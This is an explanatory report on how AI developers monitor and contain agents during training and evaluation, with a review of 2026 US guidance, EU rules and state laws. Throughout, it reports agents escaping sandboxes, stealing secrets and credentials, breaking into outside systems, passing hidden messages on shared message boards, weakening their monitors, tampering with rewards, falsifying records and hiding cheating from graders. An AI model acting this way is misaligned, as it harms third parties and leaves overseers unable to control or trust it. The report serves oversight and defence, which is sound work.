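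OpenAI monitors every reinforcement-learning run and evaluation of models at least as capable as Astra. It also monitors most workloads of other models it rates above GPT-5.5 Thinking, an earlier model, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments*. Concentrating on the most capable models is reasonable because they can do the most harm. However, staff then have to estimate a new checkpoint's capability before they finish testing it, and a low estimate could leave it with too little monitoring.

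### When an alert reaches a person

High-priority security alerts usually reach OpenAI's security and training teams within 15 minutes, provided that paging, the system that notifies on-call staff, is switched on. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* (2026) adds that only alerts at the highest severity level, P0, page the security team immediately. The paging rules depend on the workload:

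| Workload | When an alert can page staff |
|---|---|
| Frontier training | At any hour |
| Internal Codex traffic | Never, because paging is off |
| Everything else, including evaluations | During office hours |

OpenAI says it set these limits because of false alarms, but they are severe. Office hours of nine to five on weekdays cover 40 of the 168 hours in a week, or 24%. An alert raised just after five on a Friday would wait almost 64 hours.

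The July intrusion began in evaluations, which are in the office-hours group. The alert that finally led OpenAI to stop its agents came early on a Sunday morning in San Francisco, from a separate cybersecurity tool that may follow different paging rules. If a misalignment monitor had raised the alert instead, under the October rules, nobody would have received a page until Monday morning, about 28 hours later, whereas the agents took less than three hours to read 956 secrets.

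Automatic pauses could close most of this gap. NDTV Profit reports that some critical alerts can already pause the affected workload during an investigation. OpenAI is also building a safeguard that would pause the activity if nobody dismissed a critical alert within 30 minutes. This safeguard could stop a dangerous run at night without waking anyone.

But the disruption from the 30-minute pause also depends on the false-alarm rate. If the monitors raised ten false critical alerts over a weekend, ten harmless jobs could stop until Monday. Researchers would soon ask for exemptions or a higher threshold. Thirty minutes is also too long to stop some attacks. An agent that can steal a password in five minutes will have finished before the pause, although the pause may still prevent it from using the password to do more harm.

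### Anthropic's blocking classifier

OpenAI's internal monitors mostly run asynchronously. After July, Anthropic added a classifier that blocks flagged tool calls before they run, then ends the task and alerts a person. It checks for models that aggressively probe their test environment, try to escape from it, or unexpectedly gain internet access.

Blocking requires a much lower false-alarm rate than a later review. If the classifier wrongly blocked 0.1% of harmless calls, a run of 500 calls would have a 39% chance of ending early for no reason:

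1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.39

An evaluation that lost so many runs would give a misleading score, with the longest tasks affected most. Cybersecurity tests are also hard for the classifier, because the model is supposed to attack the target but not the sandbox. A developer can use a narrow classifier to block the clearest dangers and a broader monitor to review everything else. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* likewise lists both blocking safeguards and monitoring, along with sandboxing and alignment.

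Anthropic admitted that before July it had relied largely on a single defence, the configuration of the test environment. It has since moved its high-risk cybersecurity sandboxes to stronger isolation, and it has models try to break out so that staff can fix the weaknesses. Automated monitors searched transcripts from recent internal evaluations and found several faulty configurations that models had used, but no case of a model breaking through the sandbox to reach a forbidden outside system.

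The break-ins had happened on a partner's machines, so Anthropic also asked outside testers of unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to follow a set of rules:

- Check before every evaluation that the sandbox is closed.
- Have the model try to escape first, under close supervision and without internet access.
- Confirm that each task can be solved.
- State in the prompt which targets, actions and networks are allowed.
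- Run a continuous monitor that knows this scope, alerts a person to any violation and ends the run.

The prompt must state its limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") instead of claims about the environment ("You do not have internet access"). In the evaluations that went wrong, the claim was false. An instruction still applies even if someone misconfigures the network, and it gives the monitor a rule to check. In October, Anthropic went further and cut off live internet access in all its internal evaluations, according to Diario TI.

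Anthropic also expanded its offline monitoring to most other internal agent use involving its most advanced models. METR reviewed Anthropic's August risk report in October and concluded that the risk was low, but attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities rather than to the safeguards. If METR is right, the same monitoring would provide much less reassurance for a more capable model.

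### Monitoring a model without training it to hide

Monitoring a training run is harder than monitoring an evaluation because the run changes the model. Suppose a model can earn the full reward on a task by cheating either openly or secretly. If the developer takes away the reward whenever a monitor flags cheating, only secret cheating still earns it, so training makes secret cheating more common.

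Removing flagged runs from the training data has a similar effect, because the open cheats stop influencing the weights while the secret ones that the monitor missed still do. OpenAI therefore doesn't change a run's reward or remove the run when a misalignment monitor flags it.

This policy avoids favouring concealment, but it allows training to reinforce behaviour the company knows is bad. To test how harmful this can be, Anthropic trained a model on 80 real tasks that models had cheated on or could cheat on. In simulations, the model broke out of its sandbox and attacked other systems, including those of outside organisations. It also tampered with its own reward and tried to get around monitoring to cheat. Anthropic's production models did not misbehave to the same degree in the cybersecurity simulations. The experiment used an unusually concentrated set of bad tasks, so it doesn't show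 how much damage a few of them would do in an ordinary training run.

When monitoring flags cheating, the safest response is probably to repair the task so that cheating no longer earns a reward. Developers can also return to an earlier checkpoint. In February 2026, Anthropic noticed that Claude Mythos Preview was writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code, even in tasks that mentioned no reviewer, and adding excessive caveats to earn a reward meant for honesty. The company discarded three days of training, changed the tasks and resumed from a checkpoint saved before the model had learned these habits. Each day that such a problem goes undetected adds to the training that the company has to repeat.

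A blocking classifier can also cause problems in reinforcement learning by changing what the model learns. If the classifier ends a task, the model may receive no reward and learn from that either to stay inside the sandbox or to try something the classifier doesn't recognise. Anthropic therefore used its modified version in higher-risk training. By the end of August, most of its reinforcement learning had resumed, but some high-risk tasks were still waiting for a manual review and others needed an updated classifier.

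Developers also use monitoring during training to measure how well a model behaves. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026), published in December, lists monitoring alongside fixed tests and adversarial audits. If the share of flagged runs rises from 0.1% to 0.5% over a week of training, something has probably gone wrong with the tasks or the model. A falling share is harder to interpret, because the model may be misbehaving less or hiding its misbehavior better. The share is a more reliable measure if the flags have never affected the reward.

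### What Google DeepMind has published

Google DeepMind has released less about how it monitors its agents. Its roadmap of 18 June 2026 predates the July disclosures and, according to Diario TI's summary, borrows from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of the methods that human intruders use. A security team can ask, for each method in the catalogue, which log would record an agent trying it.

The roadmap proposes three measures for a monitoring system: coverage, the ability to detect harmful behaviour, and response time. Together they give a rough estimate of how often the system would stop an incident:

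chance of stopping it in time = coverage × detection rate × chance of a timely response

The formula gives 68% for 95% coverage, an 80% detection rate and a timely response to 90% of alerts. If staff could respond only during office hours and every attack finished within an hour, the chance of a timely response would fall to about 24% and the result to 18%. Coverage is 95% in both cases, so a developer shouldn't publish it alone.

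DeepMind based a live monitor for its Gemini Spark agent on its prototype monitor for coding agents. John "Four" Flynn, a DeepMind vice president of security, told *Fortune* that part of the plan was already in use. The company has not said which part, and *Diario TI* found no published outside review of DeepMind's system. The available evidence is therefore enough to judge the plan, but not how well it works.

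### A replay and a live case

OpenAI tested its expanded system by replaying the recorded behaviour of the July agents. In the replay, the monitors alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents first escaped from their sandbox, and more than 30 hours before the breach of Hugging Face. OpenAI believes such an alert would have given its staff time to stop the agents "well before our models were able to access external services", The Tribune reported.

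It is unclear which moment OpenAI counts as the escape. Agents first reached the internet at 00:06 on 8 July. If the replay had started there, the warning would have come about 76 hours before a Hugging Face server returned confidential data to one of them. OpenAI may have counted from a later event, such as an agent taking control of the virtual machine around its container on 9 July. In that case, some agents would already have been online for about a day, and OpenAI's remark about external services would be hard to explain.

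A replay's larger weakness is that the company already knows what happened. OpenAI expanded its monitors after studying the July incident, and it uses recorded incidents to evaluate them. Suppose a company tries ten versions of a monitor, each with an independent 50% chance of catching any given incident in time. The chance that at least one catches the recorded incident is 99.9%. The company can then choose that version and truthfully report that it caught the incident, but that version would still miss about half of new incidents.

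A replay also doesn't test how people respond to an alert. On 27 June, OpenAI's responders received an alert, traced it to the right evaluation and let the evaluation continue. In a replay, nobody has to decide whether to interrupt a valuable experiment at an inconvenient hour. The recorded agents can't react to the monitor either, whereas a live agent might change its behaviour after a blocked attempt.

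In September, a model reached the internet during a training run from an environment that OpenAI had meant to isolate. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* attributes this to a misconfiguration of DNS, the system that translates domain names into network addresses. The monitors flagged the escape within 15 minutes, and a person began to review it three minutes later. OpenAI then paused frontier reinforcement learning for 11 days, until 1 October, while it strengthened its containment.

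Nobody had chosen the September case in advance, and staff had to respond while the run was still in progress. This differs greatly from July, when OpenAI's agents had been online for more than 11 days before the alert that led to their being stopped. However, the September case happened in frontier training, the only workload whose alerts can page someone at any hour, so it is weak evidence of how quickly OpenAI would respond to a problem in an evaluation on a Sunday.

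A single detection is also weak evidence about the detection rate. Even if OpenAI had picked the case at random, catching one incident out of one would be consistent with a true rate as low as 5%, at the 95% confidence level. The case was not random, because an escape that the monitors missed might still be unknown.

OpenAI's other tests use simulated attacks and artificial transcripts. Monitors based on its GPT-5.6 Sol model detected significantly more cases than those based on two related models, Terra and Luna. OpenAI acknowledges that part of the advantage came from instructions it had optimised for Sol, and its October post gave no detection rates, according to Diario TI.

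It is also uncertain whether Sol can be trusted, because agents running on it took part in the July attack. A model might overlook behaviour that it would judge acceptable in itself. Anthropic's offline monitors are weaker than the models they watch, which may make them less likely to deceive their developer but also makes them easier to fool. Neither choice is clearly better. A developer could use monitors from different model families to reduce the chance that they all make the same mistake.

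### Safety cases for monitoring

Outside reviewers found incomplete monitoring coverage at OpenAI and Anthropic, and OpenAI's agents have weakened monitoring on work they launched, as Help Net Security reports. In response, OpenAI intends to demand a safety case for the monitoring of each type of workload, with automatic termination for those that don't meet the standard.

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Engineers have long written safety cases for nuclear plants and railways. For an AI workload, the developer would have to explain what could go wrong, which monitor would detect it, and how quickly someone would stop it. The developer could no longer assume that a run is safe because it has triggered no alerts.

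Automatic termination would make the requirement harder to ignore if the scheduler or another service outside the agents' control enforced it. The scheduler could refuse to start a job without an approved safety case, and stop a job if its monitor stopped receiving records. Without this enforcement, a busy team might start the job first and write the safety case later.

Ideally, a developer would complete the safety case for a frontier model before training begins, because an unsafe model could do harm long before its release. But the finished model doesn't exist yet, so the evidence has to come from earlier models, which may be less capable or easier to monitor. A useful safety case would list the checkpoints at which staff must repeat the tests and the results that would stop the run. Without such limits, a company that had already spent heavily on training would be under pressure to accept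 a weak result.

The company also has an interest in approving its own argument. monika_j and Hobbhahn (2026), in *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring*, propose that independent evaluators work inside the developer and test its claims. Their list of claims about detection includes the following:

- Coverage: monitors run in every internal setting where the developer uses its models.
- Capability: the monitors would detect a rogue internal deployment, roughly a model running inside the company outside its control.
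- Trust: the developer has good reason to trust the monitors themselves.

An evaluator could check coverage by comparing the number of monitored jobs with the scheduler's count, and could plant test runs to check what the monitoring can detect. These checks would provide stronger evidence than a replay because the developer wouldn't choose the cases. Hobbhahn's organisation, Apollo Research, has announced a first pilot with OpenAI. The proposal covers only whether the developer would notice a model evading its monitor and disclose the incident appropriately. It doesn't cover containment, so a full safety case would also need evidence that staff can stop the run in time.

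## Official guidance and law up to December 2026

Developers choose whether to write a safety case for their monitoring and decide what it has to prove. On 16 October 2026, the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA proposed some common expectations in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*. The document sets out ten voluntary practices for incidents during training and evaluation, and followed that summer's break-ins by developers' own agents. CISA said it was particularly meant for "pre-deployment, cutting edge SI agents with reduced safeguards", according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*.

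US agencies now write "super intelligence" (SI) instead of "artificial intelligence". ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* reports that an executive order requires the new term in official communications and in documents other than statutes. A Russian-language article, *США разработали протокол на случай выхода ИИ-агентов из-под контроля* (2026), gives the order's number as 14434. The term does not indicate how capable a system is, so an "SI agent" in a federal document may be an ordinary coding agent.

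### The ten practices

| Stage | Practices | Examples of what the agencies recommend |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. Technical controls<br>2. Readiness of the organisation and its staff | The least access each task needs; a monitored gateway for network traffic; drills; outside auditors |
| Detect | 3. Monitoring for unexpected activity<br>4. Validating and securing the monitors | Decoys outside an agent's permitted area; simulated attacks on the monitors |
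| Respond | 5. Collecting, keeping and analysing evidence<br>6. Stopping undesired activity | Tamper-resistant logs; automatic shutdown; cancelled credentials |
| Recover | 7. Verifying and strengthening containment before a restart | Tests of monitors, logs and network limits |
| Report | 8. Coordinating with affected parties<br>9. Notifying government<br>10. Sharing information publicly | Timelines and transcripts for the victims' security staff |

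Most of this guidance is ordinary cybersecurity, and the agencies build on SP 800-61, NIST's general guide to incident response. The main change is that developers should expect agents to "frequently locate and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities", so a small mistake in a sandbox's settings is more urgent than it would be on an office network.

The agencies also want senior leaders to be satisfied with the risk before a run starts or resumes. Johnson (2026), in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, notes that the guidance calls for executives to learn about the relevant risks first. OpenAI's decision-makers knew too little when they restarted cybersecurity tests on 7 July 2026.

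### Control incidents and near-misses

The joint document defines a control incident as significant actions that neither the operator nor an attacker directed. The actions must compromise policies, controls or security measures that the operator imposed, explicitly or implicitly, to define the task's scope or ensure human oversight. The incident doesn't have to affect anyone outside the company.

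A near-miss is an event that did not become a control incident but "presented a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of doing so". If an agent tries a stolen password and the server rejects it, the attempt could be a near-miss, but a cluster that logs only successful actions would not record it.

The word "implicit" makes the definition much broader. When Claude sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police, its instructions did not mention submitting forms, but its operator is very unlikely to have wanted it to invent evidence about a homicide. The agencies' examples include communicating with outsiders or making payments without authorisation, and exploiting a misconfiguration that a person introduced by mistake. The last example fits the Anthropic tests in which staff wrongly believed the machines were offline.

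The word "significant" is harder to apply because NIST, NSA and CISA ask each developer to set its own criteria and severity scores. They list severity scoring as a subject for future work. Until there is a common scale, two developers could log the same events and report different numbers of incidents. For example, OpenAI rated an agent's failed attempts to enter other employees' containers as low severity, but another company might have counted them as a near-miss.

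The NSA (2026) press release uses a looser definition, describing control incidents as significant actions "with real-world impacts that are outside of the user's intent". An agent's tampering with a monitor inside its sandbox might not meet this definition, although it could easily meet the one in the joint document. A developer that wants to catch problems early should use the joint document's definition.

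### Monitoring the agents and checking the monitors

Before monitoring an agent, the developer should define its security boundary and the actions it may take. The agencies then recommend monitoring the model, harness, host and network, according to National Law Review. This monitoring includes the agent's reasoning, outputs and actions.

They also suggest placing decoys, or "canaries", where an agent should never go. A canary can reveal an escape even if every other monitor missed the steps that led to it, but only if the agent happens to find the decoy.

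Agents should have no access to the monitoring software or its logs. Developers should treat an agent's output as a possible attack on the monitor, because a monitor that is a language model reads whatever the agent writes, including text intended to mislead it. The agencies therefore recommend that both people and AI systems attack the monitors to find their weaknesses. AI systems should do this only where an action outside the agreed scope couldn't harm critical systems.

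Johnson interprets the guidance as a warning against relying solely on AI to monitor AI. The sentence he quotes is narrower, because it concerns testing controls before they are used. A developer could have people test its monitors thoroughly and still leave nearly all the daily monitoring to models. Chris Painter, METR's president, told Congress in October that this reliance on models had become standard practice because there is so much data to examine.

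### Evidence to preserve

After an incident, the agencies recommend keeping the following, as far as the investigation needs it:

- time-stamped logs that resist tampering and are detailed enough to reconstruct the agent's steps, tool calls and reasoning
- sandbox and network logs
- actions and tool calls that the system rejected
- model weights and intermediate checkpoints
- the environments in which the agent ran

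Rejected calls show what the agent was trying to do before it found a way that worked. With the weights, investigators can rerun the same version of the model to see how often it repeats the behaviour. A later version might behave differently.

Checkpoints can take up terabytes, so it is sensible to limit this recommendation to what an investigation needs. But it only works if the developer notices the incident before routine clean-up deletes the evidence. Anthropic took six to eight months to find Claude's break-in of January 2026. A company that took that long and deleted old checkpoints after three months could follow the recommendation from the day of discovery and still have no copy of the model involved.

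People should verify the key facts, and models from a different family should cross-check the analysis. METR and Redwood Research could have used such a cross-check in their investigation of the July intrusion, because GPT-5.6 Sol did most of the reading and some of the attacking agents ran on the same model.

### Stopping a run when its monitor fails

The Vanguard USA reports that the agencies recommend policies for shutting down agents when there is unintended activity, when controls fail, or when monitors stop working or show signs of tampering. Under such a policy, a broken monitor is a reason to stop the agents even if nobody has seen them do anything wrong.

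If OpenAI had had a policy broad enough to cover stolen monitoring credentials, the runs of 19 July would have ended almost three hours before responders stopped them.

A strict rule can also be disruptive. Suppose each monitor must confirm every minute that it is working, and the scheduler stops a job after one missed confirmation. A brief network fault could then stop thousands of harmless jobs. Waiting for ten missed confirmations would prevent most of these interruptions, but would let an agent run unmonitored for ten minutes if its monitor failed. A developer could choose a short limit for cybersecurity tests and a longer one for low-risk jobs.

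The agencies recommend automatically stopping the affected runs, pausing agents similar to the one that caused the alert, and investigating whether those agents were involved or had escaped the same controls. Staff should then revoke the credentials that agents accessed, rebuild compromised systems, and remove any hidden access or message channels.

### Checks before restarting

A developer should rebuild from verified versions of the weights, harness, container images and tool settings. It should then confirm that its monitors, logs, network limits, shutdown mechanisms and permission limits all work. It should also check that the strengthened controls would have caught the original incident, for example by replaying it, and record who accepted the remaining risk.

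These checks are more demanding than retesting the repaired flaw. OpenAI's rebuilt package mirror would probably have passed a basic connection test in July, yet agents regained internet access within two days. Searching for other agents that had used the mirror might have been more useful, because it could have revealed how many were cooperating.

For incidents during training, the agencies also recommend "training-safe recovery", which means that the developer's response should neither reinforce the behaviour that led to the incident nor make future misbehaviour harder to detect. Leaving flagged runs in the training data, as OpenAI does, could reinforce the behaviour, while removing them could make misbehaviour harder to detect, so repairing the task fits this advice best.

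### Identity records and victims

Parnes, whose company Mitiga is a security vendor, extends his complaint about missing identity records to the access tokens and service accounts that agents use to reach other systems. He also objects that the guidance addresses developers rather than the organisations their agents break into.

The document omits identity from its list of layers to monitor but covers it elsewhere. The agencies recommend managing credentials, granting only the access each task needs, and revoking credentials after an incident. According to ExecutiveGov, the document also refers to NIST IR 8587, a report on protecting identity tokens. The omission therefore affects detection more than prevention or response.

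Leaving identity off the list is still a serious omission, because a stolen token can look normal at the other layers. ExecutiveGov reports that participants in NIST's May workshop had already called for better management of the accounts and permissions that agents use. They also warned that isolating one machine may not stop an agent with access to several connected services. The agencies could have added identity without departing from their own advice.

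The agencies ask developers to set up a channel through which affected third parties can report incidents. They also ask developers to notify everyone whose systems an agent compromised, including those that were not its final target, and to share timelines and transcripts with the victims' security staff. The document's stated audience is organisations that train or evaluate agents and, in some cases, those that deploy them. It contains little advice for victims themselves, such as a hospital whose server an unknown agent enters.

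Parnes also points out that developers are told to revoke only credentials "under the organization's control". This limit is unavoidable, since OpenAI cannot cancel a Hugging Face password. But it makes early notification more important, because a victim can't revoke a stolen token until it knows about the theft.

### What the EU rules cover

The US practices are voluntary. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, is binding, but it exempts much of the work on a research cluster. Article 2 excludes research, testing and development done before a company places a model on the market or puts it into service. It also excludes models that a company develops and uses solely for scientific research.

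The first exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions. The Act uses that phrase for planned trials outside a laboratory, so it is unclear whether a test that was meant to be isolated but accidentally reaches the internet would count as real-world testing.

The EU AI Act imposes more duties once a company releases a model. The strictest rules apply to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for models trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Their providers must assess risks from development as well as use, protect the model and its physical infrastructure, and report serious incidents without undue delay. The European Commission's guidelines treat later work based on the same large pre-training run as part of one model's life cycle. The rules may therefore cover an internal checkpoint descended from a released model, but they probably don't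 cover an unrelated prototype that never leaves the laboratory.

This distinction would have mattered in July, because the Act applies more clearly to GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells, than to the internal research model that most of the attacking agents used.

The Act's detailed rules on automatic event logs apply to high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. They don't specify which events a developer should log on a research cluster.

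The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, contains more specific measures. Companies can sign it to help show that they comply with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, while Meta refused. The Code's security commitments cover unreleased weights until the developer publishes or securely deletes them, but a model less capable than one already available for download is exempt.

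Signatories to the Code agree to security goals and a set of measures, or alternatives that achieve the same objectives. The measures include a register of the devices and places that hold weights, intrusion-detection tools, and a security team that responds to their alerts. The Code also recommends sandboxes to stop a model from copying itself out. It comes close to requiring monitoring of research clusters, but its security measures mainly protect the model from theft and might not reveal an agent's attack on another company.

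### State laws on internal use

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, explicitly covers models that a company uses only internally. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and places additional duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million.

These larger developers must publish a framework explaining how they protect unreleased weights, respond to critical safety incidents, and manage catastrophic risks from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their internal-use risk assessments every three months or on another reasonable schedule.

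SB 53 lets developers choose their own logs and monitors, but a large developer must follow its own framework, and California's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. A company that promised to review every agent transcript could therefore be penalised for reviewing only half. The risk of penalties also gives developers a reason to keep such promises vague.

Its incident reporting is much narrower than the joint practices would suggest. A critical safety incident is one of the following:

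- unauthorised access to, changes to or theft of model weights that leads to death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines by a threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model's use of deception to undermine its developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

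Deception that occurs in an evaluation designed to produce it doesn't count. The Hugging Face intrusion caused no reported deaths or injuries, so the last category, deception, would be the most likely to apply. Some of OpenAI's agents falsified tool records to deceive an automated scorer, and ExploitGym was not designed to test for this. OpenAI would have had to judge whether the deception showed a materially higher catastrophic risk, and reasonable people could disagree about that.

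New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Lawmakers amended it in 2026 to follow California's SB 53 more closely, but kept a shorter reporting deadline. Like SB 53, it relies mainly on a developer's published safety framework and incident reports. It doesn't list events that a research cluster must log.

Illinois has its own frontier-AI measure, SB 315. Its treatment of internal use, monitoring duties, definition of an incident and reporting deadline may differ from California's, so developers need to check each in the enacted text.

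### When the reporting clocks start

| Instrument | Event | Deadline | Start of the clock |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | The signatory becomes aware of its model's involvement |
| EU Code of Practice | Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days | Same |
| EU Code of Practice | Death | 10 days | Same |
| EU Code of Practice | Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days | Same |
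| California SB 53 | Critical safety incident | 15 days | The developer discovers the incident |
| California SB 53 | Incident with an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours | The developer discovers the risk |
| New York RAISE Act | Critical safety incident | 72 hours | The developer determines that an incident occurred, in the governor's office's description |

All these deadlines run from when the developer learns the relevant facts, not from when the agent acts. Suppose an incident on 1 March meets all three definitions and counts as a serious cybersecurity breach in the EU. If the developer discovers the incident and its model's role on 1 June, the reports are due on 4 June in New York, 6 June in the EU and 16 June in California. The developer could meet every deadline despite taking three months to notice the incident, and if it never noticed, no report would fall due.

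The wording also affects how quickly a team has to investigate. An alert may show an attack without showing that the company's own model was responsible. OpenAI read about the Hugging Face intrusion on or before 17 July but did not connect it with its agents until 20 July. The EU Code's five days would normally have started on 20 July, when OpenAI became aware of its model's involvement.

Neither the EU rules nor the California and New York laws set a maximum time to detect an incident. The joint practices call for real-time monitors, but National Law Review's account of all ten mentions no time limit. Participants in the NIST workshop had warned that agent failures may unfold faster than people can respond, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*.

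Other federal measures have not filled this gap. The White House accord that President Trump and six technology companies signed on 29 September 2026 covers internal controls and outside auditors, but it is voluntary and not legally enforceable. A pending Senate bill would require large AI suppliers to the Pentagon to report security incidents within 72 hours, according to The Vanguard USA.

The voluntary practices may still gain some legal force. National Law Review expects them to become a benchmark for whether a company acted reasonably, and the new definitions to appear in contracts, insurance questionnaires and lawsuits. A victim's lawyer could then ask why a developer had no monitor on a test that later broke into the victim's network, even if no statute required one.

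A legal limit on detection time would be hard to enforce because nobody can time an incident that remains undetected. A regulator could more easily require tests with planted incidents and ask for the share that staff detected and stopped within an hour.

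## The records an AI research cluster needs to keep

No official guide yet lists every record a developer should keep on an AI research cluster. MeriTalk reports that NIST may develop common practices for tracing what AI systems do, but NIST is still planning that work. A developer setting up its logs in late 2026 therefore has to combine voluntary guidance with lessons from that year's incidents.

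Whoever runs a research cluster has to decide what to record before anything goes wrong. Amazon Web Services (2026), a cloud provider, warns in slides on NIST's website that many customers have no prompt logs, model version history or traces of an agent's decisions, and that they can't create these records after an incident. The company sells logging services and so has a commercial interest in this warning, but the warning does apply to short-lived containers.

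The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, lists the minimum to record: prompts, outputs, tool calls, queries to retrieval systems (which look up documents for a model), and the identity of the user or system behind each interaction. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* shows that the joint practices also cover the agent's reasoning, its rejected tool calls, the host and the network.

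### The full set

In the table, "recommended" means one of these sources, or Parnes, recommends keeping the record or taking a measure that depends on it. "Inferred" means the need for the record follows from an incident or from how developers now monitor their agents.

| Layer | Record | Question it answers | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Checkpoint, and the checkpoint it came from | Which version acted, and which others share its training? | Version recommended; ancestry inferred from OpenAI's July agents |
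| Model | Sampling settings, including the limit on reasoning | Under what settings did the model act? | Inferred from OpenAI's message board |
| Model | Reasoning and output | What did the model write before and after it acted? | Recommended |
| Model | Probe scores | Did its internal activity resemble known misbehaviour? | Inferred from OpenAI's current monitoring |
| Agent software | Prompts and stated scope | What limits did the operator set? | Recommended |
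| Agent software | Tool calls and results, including rejected calls | What did the agent try to do? | Recommended |
| Agent software | Subagents | Which agent gave the order? | Inferred from Anthropic's deleted cluster jobs |
| Agent software | Context deletions | What had the agent read earlier? | Inferred from attempts to hide cheating |
| Training | Environment version | Which settings and faults did the run have? | Recommended |
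| Training | Reward, grader result, and the data the grader could read | Did training reinforce the behaviour? | Inferred from rewarded cheating |
| Training | Task solvability | Could an honest agent finish the task? | Inferred from ExploitGym's unsolved tasks |
| Host | Processes, file changes and gains in privilege | What did the machine run? | Recommended |
| Network | Connections, volumes and blocked attempts | What did the agent reach or try to reach? | Recommended |
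| Identity | Each credential issued, and every use of it | Whose permission did the agent use? | Recommended |
| Control plane | New accounts, changed rules, and the start and end of each run | Who or what changed the environment? | Recommended; cause of each run's end inferred from 12 July |
| Shared services | Every write, and the run that made it | Are separate runs communicating? | Inferred from OpenAI's message boards |
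| Monitors | Coverage, verdicts and signs that the monitor works | Could the monitor have noticed? | Recommended |

Sampling settings control how a model chooses its words and how much it may reason. OpenAI found that agents with more reasoning tokens could be more likely to join the message board, and it had allowed some agents far more tokens than its public products do. A log that contains only the model's name wouldn't show which runs had the higher limits.

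A checkpoint's ancestry matters because a fault in one environment can affect later models. The research agents that set up the 8 July message board had trained while agents were using an earlier board and reaching the internet through the package mirror. If staff know which runs a checkpoint learned from, they can look for other checkpoints that trained under the same conditions.

Training records also help staff find faults in training environments. In one of OpenAI's training tasks, an agent had to publish a post with a particular update time, but the interface had no way to set it. The agent gave itself administrator rights, changed the time and received a positive reward. If the records included each run's environment version and reward, staff could find every other run with the same fault and check how often training rewarded a similar workaround.

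OpenAI later used stored reasoning to measure how unauthorised communication between agents changed during training. The overall rate stayed fairly constant, but serious cases, such as agents sharing data they weren't meant to share, rose sharply. A simple count of flagged runs could have hidden this, so monitors should also record how severe each case was and when in training it happened.

Context deletions are easy to overlook. A long-running agent eventually runs out of room for its earlier messages, so the harness removes or summarises some of them, which is called context compaction. OpenAI reports that models sometimes misused compaction when trying to hide cheating from an automated grader. If the log keeps only the shortened context, an investigator can't tell what the agent had read before it acted, so the harness should save the removed text and the time of its removal.

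Logs from shared services need to include every kind of change. OpenAI's agents first left messages in files and later put them in folder names, so a log of only new files would have missed many of the later messages.

The control plane should also record which account or service ended each run. METR and Redwood Research still don't know why so many of the July agents stopped at the same moment on 12 July, and they might have been able to find out from this record.

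Control-plane records can also reveal a model that produces no transcript. NIST, NSA and CISA ask developers to pay particular attention to ways of copying weights or running a model without monitoring. Staff could list the processors that are running a model and investigate any that are not linked to a run that is sending transcripts.

### Identifiers that connect the records

An investigator can combine these records only if they share identifiers. Five are enough for most purposes:

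- The run ID identifies one attempt at a task.
- The agent ID identifies one agent within the run.
- The parent agent ID identifies the agent that started it.
- The checkpoint ID identifies the exact weights. It can be a hash of the file, so staff don't confuse two versions with the same name.
- The credential ID identifies the permission used to reach another system. The log should contain this ID and never the password or token itself.

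The scheduler, the harness and the identity service should issue the identifiers, because names that agents choose for themselves can mislead people. Many messages on OpenAI's message board contained the word "PHASEONE". Wijk and colleagues first thought it was a stage of the agents' joint project, and learned only on their third visit to OpenAI that it was an agent's name. A second agent with the same task had taken a similar name.

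In this invented case, an investigator starts with one network alert and works back to the transcript.

| Step | Record | What the investigator learns |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Network gateway | At 02:14:09, credential C-7719 tried to reach a forbidden outside address |
| 2 | Identity service | C-7719 belongs to agent A-3 in run R-40312 |
| 3 | Agent software | Agent A-1 started A-3 at 01:51 and asked it to find a missing file |
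| 4 | Transcript of A-3 | Tool call T-208 made the attempt at 02:14:08, after A-3 had read a note on the package mirror |
| 5 | Package mirror | Run R-39977 wrote the note, and 14 runs have read it, including R-40312 |
| 6 | Model and training records | All 15 runs use the same checkpoint, on tasks that no model has solved |

The first four steps explain the alert, and the last two show that it is part of a larger problem. Staff can then stop all 15 runs and look for others with the same checkpoint and unsolved tasks. OpenAI is developing a tool to stop evaluations by workload, type of agent or task, but such a tool can find only the runs that carry those labels.

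Without the parent agent ID, the investigator might never learn that A-1 had asked for the file. If the mirror's log had no run IDs, they would find the note but not its author or the other readers. Without a separate credential for each agent, they would have to trace addresses and ports, as in the earlier example of the shared account.

The first step also depends on a gateway that checks credentials. If an agent gets around the gateway, the only record may be from an ordinary firewall, which usually logs only addresses and ports. A credential shows only whose permission an agent used. The July agents passed credentials to one another, so another agent might have used A-3's credential. The investigator should therefore check that the request came from A-3's container.

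### What OpenTelemetry covers

Developers can take some of these fields from OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that defines shared formats for telemetry so that software from different companies can read the same records. OpenTelemetry's *Gen AI* lists field names for recording the use of generative AI systems, including prompts, model settings, tool calls and token counts.

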